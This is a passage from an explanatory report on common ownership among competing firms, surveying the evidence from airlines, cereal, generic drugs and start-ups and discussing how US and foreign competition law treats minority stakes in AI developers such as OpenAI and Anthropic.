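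The choice of market can matter as much as the ownership data. With a κ of 0.2 in each direction, two firms that split a market equally have a delta of 1,000. If the market instead includes three more developers, all five have equal market shares, and the other three have no shared investors, the delta is 2 × 0.2 × 20 × 20 = 160, which is below Elhauge's threshold.

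## What does the evidence from other industries show?

In air travel, each route between two airports can count as its own market, which avoids much of the difficulty of defining one. US fares and passenger numbers are also public. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found that fares rose on routes where the airlines' owners came to overlap more, and economists have argued about airlines ever since. Later studies of cereal, generic drugs and start-ups reached differing conclusions. In *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks*, a doctoral thesis at Berkeley, Tian (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed.

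### Fares on US airlines

Using data from 2001 to 2014, Azar and colleagues calculated the MHHI delta, the amount that common ownership adds to market concentration, for each route and quarter. They then compared changes in it with changes in fares on the same route, which removes the effect of anything that stays fixed, such as distance. An earlier version of the article, *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (2017), estimates that fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. For comparison, the industry's average net profit margin was 4% in 2015.

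Passenger numbers fell on routes where ownership overlap rose, which counts against one innocent explanation, that investors bought airline shares because they expected more demand. The results depended on each airline's largest shareholders and long-term holders. When Azar and colleagues assumed instead that small, short-term shareholders were in control, the effect disappeared.

The main weakness is that the index contains the airlines' market shares, which respond to fares. Suppose two airlines split a route equally and each has a profit weight κ of 0.2 toward the other, which gives a delta of 1,000. One of them cuts its fares, and its share of passengers grows to 80%. The delta falls to 2 × 0.2 × 80 × 20 = 640. Fares and the delta have both fallen, although the ownership of the airlines has not changed. The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a strike grounds the second airline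 and the first one raises its fares as its planes fill up, fares rise while the delta falls.

Azar and colleagues tried to get around this by studying BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another fund manager with large airline holdings. They used both firms' holdings from just before the announcement to calculate how much the deal would raise the delta on each route, then checked whether fares rose more where the predicted increase was larger. Airline shares were a tiny part of the deal, so BlackRock is unlikely to have made it because of expectations about fares.

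This test suggests that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%. But the acquisition raised them by only about half a percent on average. The larger figure comes from extrapolating that small change to all the ownership overlap in the industry, which is valid only if the effect grows in proportion to the overlap.

### The dispute over the airline results

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) argued in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* that market shares drove the entire link between the common ownership index and fares. *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022) describes their tests. They first replaced the ownership data with placebo figures while keeping the airlines' real market shares, and the link remained large. It disappeared when they used the real ownership data but froze each airline's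 market share at its level in one chosen quarter.

*A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022) found a mistake in the second test. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero but left the other airlines' shares as they were. Suppose three equal airlines serve a route, each with a κ of 0.2 toward the others, and one leaves. The frozen index falls from 1,333 to 444 because the two remaining airlines still count as having a third of the market each, even though their ownership hasn't changed. Fares usually rise when a competitor leaves, so an index that falls at the same time can hide a real link between ownership and fares.

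Azar and colleagues corrected the test by tracking κ only for pairs of airlines that both served a route in two successive quarters. With this correction, a 1,000-point rise in the delta was associated with fares about 2.4% to 3.4% higher, slightly more than in the original article. They don't claim that the link is causal, because investors may buy airline shares for reasons that also affect fares.

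In their reply, Azar and colleagues deal convincingly with the placebo test but less so with two other criticisms. One concerns their measure of control, which is based on the votes that investors report. Dennis and colleagues found that investors classify their votes inconsistently, and that the link between shared ownership and fares became statistically insignificant when they assumed that shareholders influence managers by talking to them or threatening to sell. Azar and colleagues answer that the official voting data are probably better than the substitute.

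The other criticism is that Azar and colleagues treated shareholders of bankrupt airlines as if they still had full control and a full claim on profits. At least one major airline was operating under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied. The link weakens considerably if these shareholders are assumed to have lost either right. Azar and colleagues object that Dennis and colleagues gave the lost rights to nobody, when creditors would normally get them. Neither side has tested the effect of giving them to creditors, some of whom may also own shares in other airlines.

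### Breakfast cereal

*Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) does not use the index. It uses checkout data from thousands of US shops between 2007 and 2017. Four companies sell about 85% of the cereal, and differences in their ownership help the analysis. The Kellogg Foundation, which is not diversified, owned more than 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017. The Post brands changed hands several times. If control follows shareholdings, Kellogg's would value a dollar of General Mills' profit as much as 22 cents of its own, while General Mills would value a dollar of Kellogg's profit as much as 60 cents of its own.

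They first estimated how shoppers switch between cereals when prices change. This let them calculate the profit margin that each theory of company behaviour predicts, and subtract it from the price to get the cost of making a box under that theory. Suppose a company sells a single cereal at $4 a box and loses 2.67% of its sales when it raises the price by 1%, the figure for the median cereal. If the company cares only about its own profit, its margin would be $1.50, which implies a cost of $2.50. If it also cares about its rivals' profits, its margin would be larger, so the same $4 price would imply a lower cost.

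If a theory of how companies set prices is correct, the production costs it implies shouldn't vary with things that don't affect production. The implied cost of Wheaties, for example, shouldn't depend on the price of rice, because Wheaties contain no rice. Nor should it depend on local shoppers' incomes, which may affect what they will pay but not what the cereal costs to make. Backus and colleagues found that the implied costs made the most sense if each company maximised its own profit and largely ignored its rivals' profits. Under the common ownership theory, Kellogg's should have had low margins because it had a large undiversified owner, but its margins were relatively high.

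The test rules out cereal prices reflecting 30% or more of the shared owners' incentives, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a smaller fraction from zero. The result is therefore consistent with General Mills valuing a dollar of Kellogg's profit at up to about 18 cents of its own.

Backus and colleagues also ran an airline-style regression on their cereal data. A 1,000-point rise in the MHHI went with cereal prices 3% to 4% *lower*. The index more likely picks up other things than a real tendency for shared owners to make cereal cheaper. That possibility makes the original airline result harder to trust, even after the repair.

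### Generic drugs

A shared investor may matter more for a rare, very large decision than for everyday prices. When the patent on a drug expires, other companies may sell cheap generic copies, and the original maker can lose up to 90% of its revenue from the drug. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025), in *Common Ownership and Market Entry*, studied how often generic companies entered these markets in the United States.

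Shared investors in the drug industry have an unusually strong incentive to keep generics out. Newham and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping a generic out is worth about $4.3 billion on average to the original maker, while the right to enter is worth about $204 million to the generic company. A fund with 5% of the generic company would therefore lose from entry if it owned more than about 0.24% of the original maker. In three-quarters of the pairs of listed companies in the sample, the generic company's ten largest shareholders together had more money invested in the original maker than in the generic company.

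*Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (American Economic Association, 2026), which covers 395 drugs between 2004 and 2014, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in common ownership made a generic company 13% to 16% less likely to enter a drug's market. The predicted number of generic entrants within two years was about 2.8 for a drug with no common ownership and about 1.6 at the highest level in the data. Other generic companies did not fully make up for the ones that stayed out.

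To test whether the relationship was causal, Newham and colleagues used drug companies' membership in stock market indices. When a company joins an index, index funds buy its shares regardless of its next product's prospects, so the overlap among owners rises for a reason that has little to do with any one drug. The result held under this test. The method is imperfect because companies that join an index tend to be larger, and larger companies may choose different drugs to copy.

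Lawsuits over drug patents show one way shared investors may reduce competition. *The Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Xie and Gerakos, 2020) found that the original maker of a drug was more likely to pay a generic company to stay out of the market when the generic company's shareholders owned relatively more of the original maker. This is only a correlation, but a court can see such a payment, unlike a manager's decision not to cut a price.

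Newham and colleagues also describe research by Boller and Scott Morton (2020), who found that increases in common ownership raised stock returns. Returns would rise if competition weakened, but also if shared owners made companies better run.

### Executive pay

Most of these studies don't explain how a fund with stakes in dozens of industries could influence the fare on one route. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023) offers an explanation that requires no contact between the fund and the company.

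A chief executive whose pay depends strongly on profits has good reason to cut costs, and lower costs make it worthwhile to cut prices and win customers. A shareholder who also owns shares in the company's rivals gains less from this, and so has less reason to insist on tying pay to profits. If the chief executive's pay depends little on results, costs stay higher and the company competes less hard in all its markets. This can happen without anyone discussing prices, and without the shareholders knowing which markets the company is in.

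Antón and colleagues found that managers' pay was less sensitive to performance at companies with more common ownership. They compared companies over time and also used events in which a company joined a stock index, as Backus and colleagues explain. The result fits reduced competition, but it could have other causes, such as large funds preferring managers who take fewer risks.

### Drug start-ups with a shared investor

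Venture capital firms are more like the investors in AI than index funds are, and they decide whether a start-up gets more money. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2019), later revised for the *Journal of Financial Economics*, examines what happens when one venture firm backs two start-ups working on similar drugs.

The data cover 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, at 481 US start-ups with 764 venture investors, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. About 39% of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor. Li and colleagues examined what happened to a start-up's rival after the start-up made progress. Rivals often fall back after such news regardless of who owns them, so the useful comparison is between rivals that share an investor with the leader and rivals that don't.

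When a competitor's drug project advanced, startups that shared an investor with that competitor were less likely to advance their own project or receive new venture money. The venture firm NEA, for instance, had backed both Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, which were testing obesity drugs. Rhythm reached phase 2 trials in December 2012. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. Other venture firms often don't replace the money when a shared investor leaves, possibly because they assume the investor knows something bad about the company.

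Whether this is harmful depends on why the investor does it. The effects were stronger where research was expensive, which suggests investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. They were also stronger where the drugs were technically similar and few competitors existed, which suggests investors wanted the surviving drug to face less competition. In an earlier summary, Li and colleagues reported that the anticompetitive effects were limited to markets with few competitors and to venture firms with larger stakes.

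Drug categories with more common ownership also produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding. Li and colleagues don't treat this as proof that shared investors caused the improvement. Even if shared investors did cause it, patients would care about the number and price of the drugs as well as the cost of developing them.

### Start-ups that gain from shared investors

*Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion using a change in the law. A director who hears about a business opportunity through one company normally can't pass it to another, which makes it risky for a venture firm to have directors at two similar start-ups. Between 2000 and 2016, eight US states began allowing companies to waive this duty.

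Eldar and Grennan followed about 15,000 start-ups from 1995 to 2018. After the change in its state's law, a start-up was 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another start-up in the same industry. Sharing an investor led to an estimated 1.14 extra rounds of funding, when the median start-up raised two. Start-ups with shared investors were also less likely to fail and more likely to go public or find a buyer.

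The benefits seem to come through directors. Start-ups with a shared investor had 1.8 more venture capital directors on average, and those directors often sat on other boards in the industry. Start-ups without any venture capital director gained little or nothing. These directors can pass on what they have learned about customers, recruits or mistakes, but they can also pass on secrets. The security company Alarm.com sued its investor ABS Capital for misusing confidential information after ABS backed a competitor.

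The large estimate for funding rounds assumes that the new laws increased funding only by giving start-ups shared investors. If the laws gave 11.8% of start-ups a shared investor and each of those raised 1.14 extra rounds, the average start-up raised only about 0.13 more rounds after the change. If the laws also helped start-ups in some other way, the method would multiply that help by more than eight and count it as an effect of common ownership. Eldar and Grennan ran many checks, including a survey of lawyers, but accept that they can't rule this out.

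Success for start-ups also doesn't mean that competition is healthy, because companies that compete less hard raise money more easily and fail less often too. Start-ups with a shared investor were more likely to be sold to another company in that investor's portfolio. The study counts this as a good outcome, although it may leave customers with one fewer company to choose from. In *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, Grennan and Lowry (2024) are enthusiastic about the potential for collaboration and faster innovation, but say that questions remain.

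### First and second investments

Part of the conflict between these two studies may come from how they define a competitor. Li and colleagues compare drugs for related diseases, while Eldar and Grennan use broad industries in which many companies never compete with each other. Leccese (2025) tried to reconcile the two studies in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, which sorts technology start-ups into about 200 narrow lines of business and uses funding data from 2008 to 2021.

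Leccese found that the effect of sharing an investor depends on the order of investment. A start-up whose venture investor already backed a competitor raised at least 48% more capital than a start-up without a shared investor. The competitor backed first did worse than start-ups without a shared investor, especially when competition within the portfolio was intense. When the venture firm invested in both companies in the same year, both gained.

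Some of this is selection, because a venture firm learns about a business from its first investment and chooses better the second time. The firm may then help the better company at the expense of the other. Leccese's model shows when the firm would go further and close the weaker one. Suppose a start-up that succeeds alone is worth $100 million to the investor, but two that succeed are worth $25 million each because they compete. Suppose also that the weaker company has a 30% chance of success.

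If the stronger company has a 50% chance, keeping both is worth $57.5 million on average, and keeping only the stronger one is worth $50 million, so the investor keeps the weaker one as insurance. If the stronger company's chance rises to 80%, keeping both is worth $74 million, and closing the weaker one raises that to $80 million. A shared investor who is a good backer in the uncertain early years can therefore become dangerous once a leader emerges.

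Leccese used venture firms' record of backing competitors in other industries to test whether an investor's behaviour matters apart from its choice of companies. A firm that has backed competitors elsewhere is more likely to do so again, and the test assumes that its past choices elsewhere are unrelated to a particular start-up's quality. That assumption is debatable because large, experienced venture firms are the most likely to back competitors and may also be better at choosing companies.

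### What carries over to AI developers

No study appears to have measured the effect of common ownership on prices, research or entry among AI developers. Cen and colleagues mapped the industry's ties but did not test their effects. Any estimate for AI therefore has to come from data on companies that differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in important ways.

The airline and generic drug results concern listed companies whose largest shareholders have votes and whose managers can lose their jobs. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, and Amazon and Google have none, so we can infer almost nothing about the price of Claude from the 3% to 7% figure for airline fares. The pay mechanism also fits Anthropic poorly, because each founder's shares and options were worth roughly $20 billion on average at the public offering price. A founder therefore has plenty to gain from the company's success,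 whatever a shared investor thinks about salaries.

The drug start-up results apply better to frontier AI, because money gives an investor influence even where votes don't. Li and colleagues found stronger effects where there were few competitors, research was very expensive and products were similar, as in frontier AI. Sequoia and Altimeter backed OpenAI years before they backed Anthropic. If Leccese's pattern holds, OpenAI would be the company at risk, so its 2024 attempt to keep its investors from backing rivals looks sensible.

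But shared investors may have less influence on AI developers than on drug start-ups, because most funds now own only a small part of each developer. The effects on drug start-ups were stronger when the venture firm owned a larger share. Any one of OpenAI's many backers is also easier to replace than a drug start-up's main investor, unless capital becomes scarce.

The benefits that Eldar and Grennan found may not carry over either. They depended on directors who sat on several boards, whereas Amazon and Google have no director or observer at Anthropic. Some AI investors have closer ties to the developers they fund. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee, according to Cen and colleagues. Someone in such a seat could spread useful knowledge, or secrets, if they held a similar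 position at a rival.

Market growth also weakens the incentive to hold back. Generic entry shrinks the total revenue from a drug, so a shared owner loses. A better AI model may bring in customers who previously bought nothing, so an investor with stakes in two developers could gain from a launch even if one of them lost some business. If growth slowed and developers mainly took customers from each other, the incentive would become more like the one in the drug market.

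The evidence is thinnest on supplier-investors. Newham and colleagues cite Geng and co-authors (2016), who found that shared owners of suppliers and customers can reduce *hold-up*, in which one side exploits the other once the other has committed money. Less hold-up was associated with more innovation. Anthropic has made a long purchase commitment to Amazon, so it could benefit if Amazon's stake makes Amazon a fairer supplier. But the finding does not cover suppliers that also sell a competing product, as Amazon does.

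The effects of ownership will be hard to separate from those of supply relationships, even with more data. Nvidia invested in xAI's funding round in January 2026, and xAI trained its models on 100,000 Nvidia chips. If xAI received chips sooner than its competitors, the reason could be the investment, the size of its order or both.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI comes closest to the merger of fund managers that Azar and colleagues used, because it gave Google a stake in a competing developer without Google buying shares. A researcher could check whether Google then competed less hard against xAI's Grok models than against others. But this would be a study of one event and one pair of companies, whereas the repaired airline test used about 1.2 million observations. Almost everything else about the AI market was also changing that year.

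## What does competition law already do about stakes short of control?

US officials could act without a new law if they found convincing evidence that shared owners were harming competition in AI. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers any purchase of a company's stock that may substantially lessen competition. In principle, this includes stakes of any size, even if the buyer does not gain control. Officials have rarely used section 7 against small stakes, however, because it exempts passive investors and many purchases do not have to be reported.

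### Du Pont's stake in General Motors

The leading case on minority stakes concerns a supplier that owned part of its customer. The chemical company du Pont built up a 23% stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and by the late 1940s it supplied about two-thirds of the carmaker's paint. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the stake violated section 7. Du Pont had used its position as a shareholder to win orders, which shut out other makers of paint and fabric.

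The *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas explains how courts now read the du Pont ruling. Du Pont's 23% stake gave it a great deal of influence because the other shares were spread among many holders. Courts look at an investor's whole holding, not only its latest purchase, and the government can sue whenever a threat to competition becomes evident. It sued du Pont in 1949, three decades after the purchases. A stake in Anthropic that looked harmless in 2023 could therefore face a challenge years later.

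A lower court had allowed du Pont to keep its General Motors shares if it passed most of the votes to its own shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 1961 and made du Pont sell the shares, so taking away an investor's votes does not always satisfy section 7.

Like du Pont, Amazon owns part of a major customer, in its case 14.6% of Anthropic. But Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, whereas du Pont had votes at General Motors. Anthropic also needs so much computing power that it might have placed the same orders without Amazon's investment. To win a similar case, the government would need evidence that the shares, and not just the quality or availability of Amazon's chips, brought in the business.

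US authorities have also challenged investors with stakes in two competitors. The Justice Department sued Cleveland Trust, a bank that held 27% of one company and 14% of another in the same industry. In 2007 the FTC challenged two private equity firms that wanted to acquire 22.6% of a company when they already owned half of its competitor. Both cases involved far larger holdings than any venture fund is known to have in OpenAI or Anthropic.

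### The exemption for passive investors

Section 7 exempts investors who buy stock "solely for investment" and don't use it, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. An investor loses the exemption if it later uses its shares to reduce competition. Scott Morton and Hovenkamp argue that the exemption usually won't cover large fund managers with stakes in competing firms. They note that the legal scholar David Gilo concluded in 2000 that the exemption would rule out most challenges.

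Suppliers have a weaker claim to the exemption than funds do. Amazon's investment in Anthropic was tied to purchases of Amazon's cloud services, so it would be hard to describe as solely for investment. Even when the exemption doesn't apply, the government must show that the stake is reasonably likely to harm competition, and no study has yet measured such an effect among AI developers.

Section 7 also applies only to acquisitions of stock or assets. Scott Morton and Hovenkamp point out that it does not cover a continuing relationship without one. Any challenge to SpaceX's $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing power would therefore have to rely on another law, even if the contract softened competition more than a shareholding would.

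### Texas v. BlackRock

The main current test of the exemption is a lawsuit that eleven states, led by Texas, filed against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. Two more states joined later. The states allege that the three fund managers used their shares to make coal companies produce less coal. Together the three managers owned between 25% and 34% of seven of the nine companies in the case, and about 8% and 11% of the other two.

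According to the states, the funds joined climate groups that wanted coal production to fall, announced that they would press companies to cut emissions, and then did so by voting against directors or meeting with managers. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of coal from the southern Powder River Basin, a large mining region, rose by 21.2%. The listed companies in the case cut their output of this coal by 18.2% over those years, while privately owned companies raised theirs by 6.1%. The comparison is suggestive, but it depends on the starting year. The funds argue that it should start in 2020, when the pandemic had already reduced output, and production rose when measured from that year.

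In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle largely refused to dismiss the case. The funds had argued that shareholders "use" stock to reduce competition only when they do something drastic, such as demanding seats on the board. Kernodle disagreed, because the words "by voting or otherwise" have no such limit. The FTC and the Justice Department had supported the states on this point. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Kernodle did not find that the funds had done anything wrong.

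Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and accept limits on its conduct for five years, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. It will not press companies to cut carbon emissions or try to influence them by threatening to sell shares. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) adds that Vanguard will not nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. The states had asked the court to make the funds sell shares, but Vanguard kept its holdings. The settlement therefore limits Vanguard's influence without changing its financial interest in less competition.

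BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. They asked for judgment on part of it, arguing that the causal chain from their investments to household electricity prices runs through several other markets (MLex, *BlackRock, State Street file reply for judgment against US states' antitrust claims*, 2026). On November 2, 2026, Judge Kernodle narrowed the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the funds reduced competition.

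A victory for the states would not make common ownership unlawful in itself. Their case depends on public pledges, recorded votes and meetings, and on an alleged agreement among the three funds. An investor in OpenAI and Anthropic that never urged either to take business from the other would leave no such evidence. The case would also offer little guidance on a supplier that threatened to deliver chips late, because the supplier would be using its contract rather than its shareholding.

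Fund managers may still respond by owning less. S&P Global (2025) reported that the case could lead to a large withdrawal of investment from listed coal companies. If so, a lawsuit meant to increase coal production could make it harder for those companies to raise money.

### Which purchases must be reported

Officials usually learn about large deals through pre-merger notification. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report purchases above a certain size to the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that this lets officials object while the companies are still separate. A purchase that doesn't have to be reported can still violate section 7, but officials have to discover it for themselves.

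An investor need not report a stake of up to 10% that it holds solely for investment. In an FTC (1996) example, a buyer acquires 6% of a company solely for investment and so files nothing. If it later wants another 7%, the exemption no longer applies, whatever its intentions, because it would own 13%.

Non-voting stock doesn't count toward the size of a deal. In one case that FTC staff considered, a buyer was paying $60 million for a whole company, including about $49.7 million for non-voting stock, so only the remaining $10.3 million counted. By this method, Google's $10 billion purchase of non-voting Anthropic shares in November 2026 would count as zero.

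Investors also don't have to report buying convertible notes, but they may have to report exchanging them for voting shares. Berkshire Hathaway paid an $896,000 penalty in 2014 for failing to report such an exchange, according to vLex's *Not Just Mergers*. Amazon's notes convert into non-voting stock, so Amazon could probably raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% without filing a report.

US officials have considered tightening these rules. In the *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued in March, the FTC and the Justice Department asked whether the investment exemption should exclude anyone who uses shares to influence a company's prices, quality or output. They also raised the concern that by the time an investor converts convertible securities and files a report, the deal may already have removed a competitor from the market.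 Acting on either point would not clearly extend the rules to stock that never carries a vote for its holder.

The Managed Funds Association (2026), a trade group for hedge funds and private credit funds, asked for a filing exemption for every stake of up to 10%, whatever the investor intends. It also wants to exempt note conversions that don't give the investor control, if the investor has already reported an earlier purchase of shares. Filing fees start at $35,000 and can exceed $2.4 million. The group says that doubts about the current exemption discourage investors from talking to companies.

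The Managed Funds Association points out that the authorities have not challenged a stake of 10% or less since the notification rules began in 1978. Funds, trusts and similar vehicles reported 913 purchases between 2007 and 2024, and only three led to an in-depth investigation. These figures suggest that most small stakes are harmless, but they can't show that all are. Passive investors with 10% or less don't have to file, so officials never see many of these stakes. The group also says its members rarely compete or trade with the companies they invest in, which is plainly untrue of Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

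A proposal from the FTC (2020), which never became law, took account of that difference. It would have exempted stakes of up to 10% unless the buyer already had a "competitively significant relationship" with the company. It treated owning more than 1% of a competitor as such a relationship, so it would have kept many shared investors within the notification system. The American Antitrust Institute (2021), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, objected that partial owners could use the exemption to exert influence without scrutiny.

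A new rule may come soon. According to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, a court struck down an expanded version of the notification form earlier in 2026, and the government's appeal is on hold until December 31 while officials review public comments. Officials would learn more from a longer form about the deals companies report, but the form would not by itself make non-voting stakes reportable.

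### Shared directors and observers

Section 8 of the Clayton Act is closer to a fixed rule. It bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size, and the government doesn't have to prove harm. The Antitrust Chronicle (2023) notes that the EU has no equivalent ban.

The exceptions to the ban on shared directors in Title 15 of the U.S. Code could matter for technology giants. Two competitors may share a director if either company's competing products bring in less than 2% of its total sales. A company with $400 billion in annual sales could share a director with an AI developer as long as it sold less than $8 billion of competing products. A start-up with $1 billion in sales would reach the same limit at $20 million. Holian (2023) cites such details as evidence that Congress never intended an unlimited ban.

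The text covers a "director or officer" and does not mention board observers. In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department argued in a filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the ban can apply to observers too. A court that read the text literally could disagree, because Congress defined "officer" narrowly, as someone the board elects or chooses. The question does not affect Amazon or Google at Anthropic, because they have no observers there.

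### Tests in other countries

Under British merger law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives the buyer *material influence*, meaning the power to affect a company's policy without controlling it. The CMA normally assumes that a stake above 25% brings such influence, and may look at stakes of 15% or more. It also considers board seats, contracts and financial dependence. The broadcaster BSkyB, for example, had to cut its 17.9% stake in its rival ITV to below 7.5%.

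Germany reviews purchases of 25% or more of a company's shares, and smaller purchases that bring "competitively significant influence". In 2008 its competition authority prohibited the Austrian company A-Tec from holding 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. A-Tec could have blocked important decisions with that stake because so few of the other shareholders attended meetings.

EU merger law covers a stake only if it gives the investor control, defined as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. Ryanair's stake in Aer Lingus, a rival airline, shows how much the choice of test matters. When the European Commission blocked Ryanair's takeover bid in 2007, it had no power to make Ryanair sell its existing stake of about 25%. Ryanair then raised the stake to almost 30%. The British competition authority later reviewed it and ordered Ryanair to reduce it to 5%.

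The Commission proposed in 2014 to extend its powers to some minority stakes, but dropped the idea after companies complained about the extra filings. It began rewriting its merger guidelines in 2025. Guidelines can change how officials assess a deal, but bringing stakes without control under the merger regulation would require new legislation. The British government promised in 2025 to consult on making the material influence test more predictable for businesses.

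Chile requires companies to report stakes in competitors rather than submit them for review. Since 2016, a company that buys more than 10% of a competitor has had to inform the competition authority within 60 days of completing the purchase, if both companies are above a modest size. The rule counts shares of capital, so an investor can't avoid it by giving up votes. It doesn't forbid the stake, but officials can see which competitors own parts of each other.

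### What authorities decided about AI partnerships

These tests have had little effect on AI. According to Vaithyanathan's survey, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI companies and large technology companies since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law. The survey omits the British review of Google and Anthropic. The table lists the main decisions about stakes and partnerships.

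| Authority | Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Microsoft–OpenAI | Outside merger control (2023) | OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence |
| UK | Amazon–Anthropic | Outside merger control (2024) | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market shares were too small |
| UK | Google–Anthropic | Outside merger control (2024) | Google had not gained material influence |
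| UK | Microsoft–OpenAI | Outside merger control (2025) | Microsoft had influence but had not moved up to control |
| Brazil | Microsoft–Mistral | Outside merger control (2026) | Did not meet the conditions for review |

The British decision on Microsoft and OpenAI is the most revealing. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI through its investment, informal access to OpenAI's governance, supply of computing power and licence to OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal is completed and made public. It could therefore open a new case only if Microsoft had since moved from material influence to control.

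To decide that, the CMA looked at how dependent OpenAI was on Microsoft. Vaithyanathan explains that OpenAI had by then raised money from other investors and gained the right to buy computing power elsewhere, which persuaded the CMA that Microsoft was not in control. The new investors included Thrive Capital and, through the Stargate project, MGX and SoftBank. Raising money from many investors can therefore make a developer less dependent on any one of them, even if some also own part of its rivals.

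Germany's competition authority reached a similar result for a different reason. It concluded that Microsoft probably had enough influence over OpenAI to meet the legal test, but that OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft acquired that influence. The authority warned that it might look again if Microsoft's influence grew. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

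Size would be a much weaker defence today. When the CMA reviewed Amazon's stake, a company generally needed more than £70 million of UK sales to be covered on size alone, and the threshold is now £100 million. Anthropic took in about $17 billion between July and September 2026, so it would pass the threshold in that quarter alone if just 1% of its revenue came from the UK. The CMA would still have to find that Amazon had gained a new level of influence.

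Brazil has been the most willing to look past the form of a deal. Its competition authority ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI company, after Microsoft had largely taken over Inflection's staff and technology. The authority used a power to examine deals below the revenue limits because the arrangement had much the same effect as an ordinary takeover. But in 2026 it decided that Microsoft's investment in Mistral, Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI and Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai all fell outside its merger rules. The Run:ai decision can't be explained by a lack of control, since Nvidia bought the whole company, and was probably due to low local revenue.

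The CMA had reviewed the Inflection deal too and cleared it because it expected no serious harm to competition. The case shows that merger law can apply to an unusual AI deal when the buyer takes over most of a business. Merger law has much more difficulty with an investor that leaves the business intact.

The United States studied the partnerships instead of reviewing them as mergers. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their deals. The staff report (FTC, 2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies confidential information that their competitors lack. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

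The report came out three days before a new administration took office. No public enforcement action against the three partnerships appears to have followed. The later request for comments on notification rules addresses deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology, but such deals raise a different problem from owning shares in two competitors.

### Would a wider test catch ordinary investment?

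Vaithyanathan argues that merger law can miss a supplier that builds up stakes and contracts across several developers, because authorities review one deal at a time and ask whether it gives enough power over one company to meet the legal threshold. Lawyers know that threshold and can design deals to stay below it. Authorities can act later against a company's conduct, but by then a developer may be too dependent on its supplier to switch easily.

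The counterargument is that a stake below the threshold is usually just an investment. A start-up may need money within weeks and could lose the funding because of a long review. The Managed Funds Association argues that reporting costs can make a full takeover more attractive than a minority stake, which would leave fewer independent companies. Vaithyanathan accepts that a test broad enough to catch dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment, unless authorities found a reliable way to tell the two apart.

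The AI reviews only partly support the first argument. Several deals escaped review because the developer's local sales were too small or the authority was too late, and fixing those problems doesn't require a wider definition of influence. An authority could instead get the power to examine certain deals regardless of revenue, as Brazil's already can. Google's stake in Anthropic is a better example of the blind spot, because the CMA found that it gave Google too little influence to qualify for review, yet it still gives Google a reason to compete less hard against Anthropic.

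A narrow reporting duty could cover such stakes without affecting most investors. Among shareholdings of known size, a rule like Chile's would probably apply to Microsoft's 24% of OpenAI and to Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, because all three sell their own AI models. It would not apply to Sequoia, Iconiq or the other venture funds, which don't compete with the companies they back. To learn about those funds, officials would have to require reports from anyone with stakes in two competitors and set the threshold much lower than 10%.

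## How do caps on one owner across rival firms work in practice?

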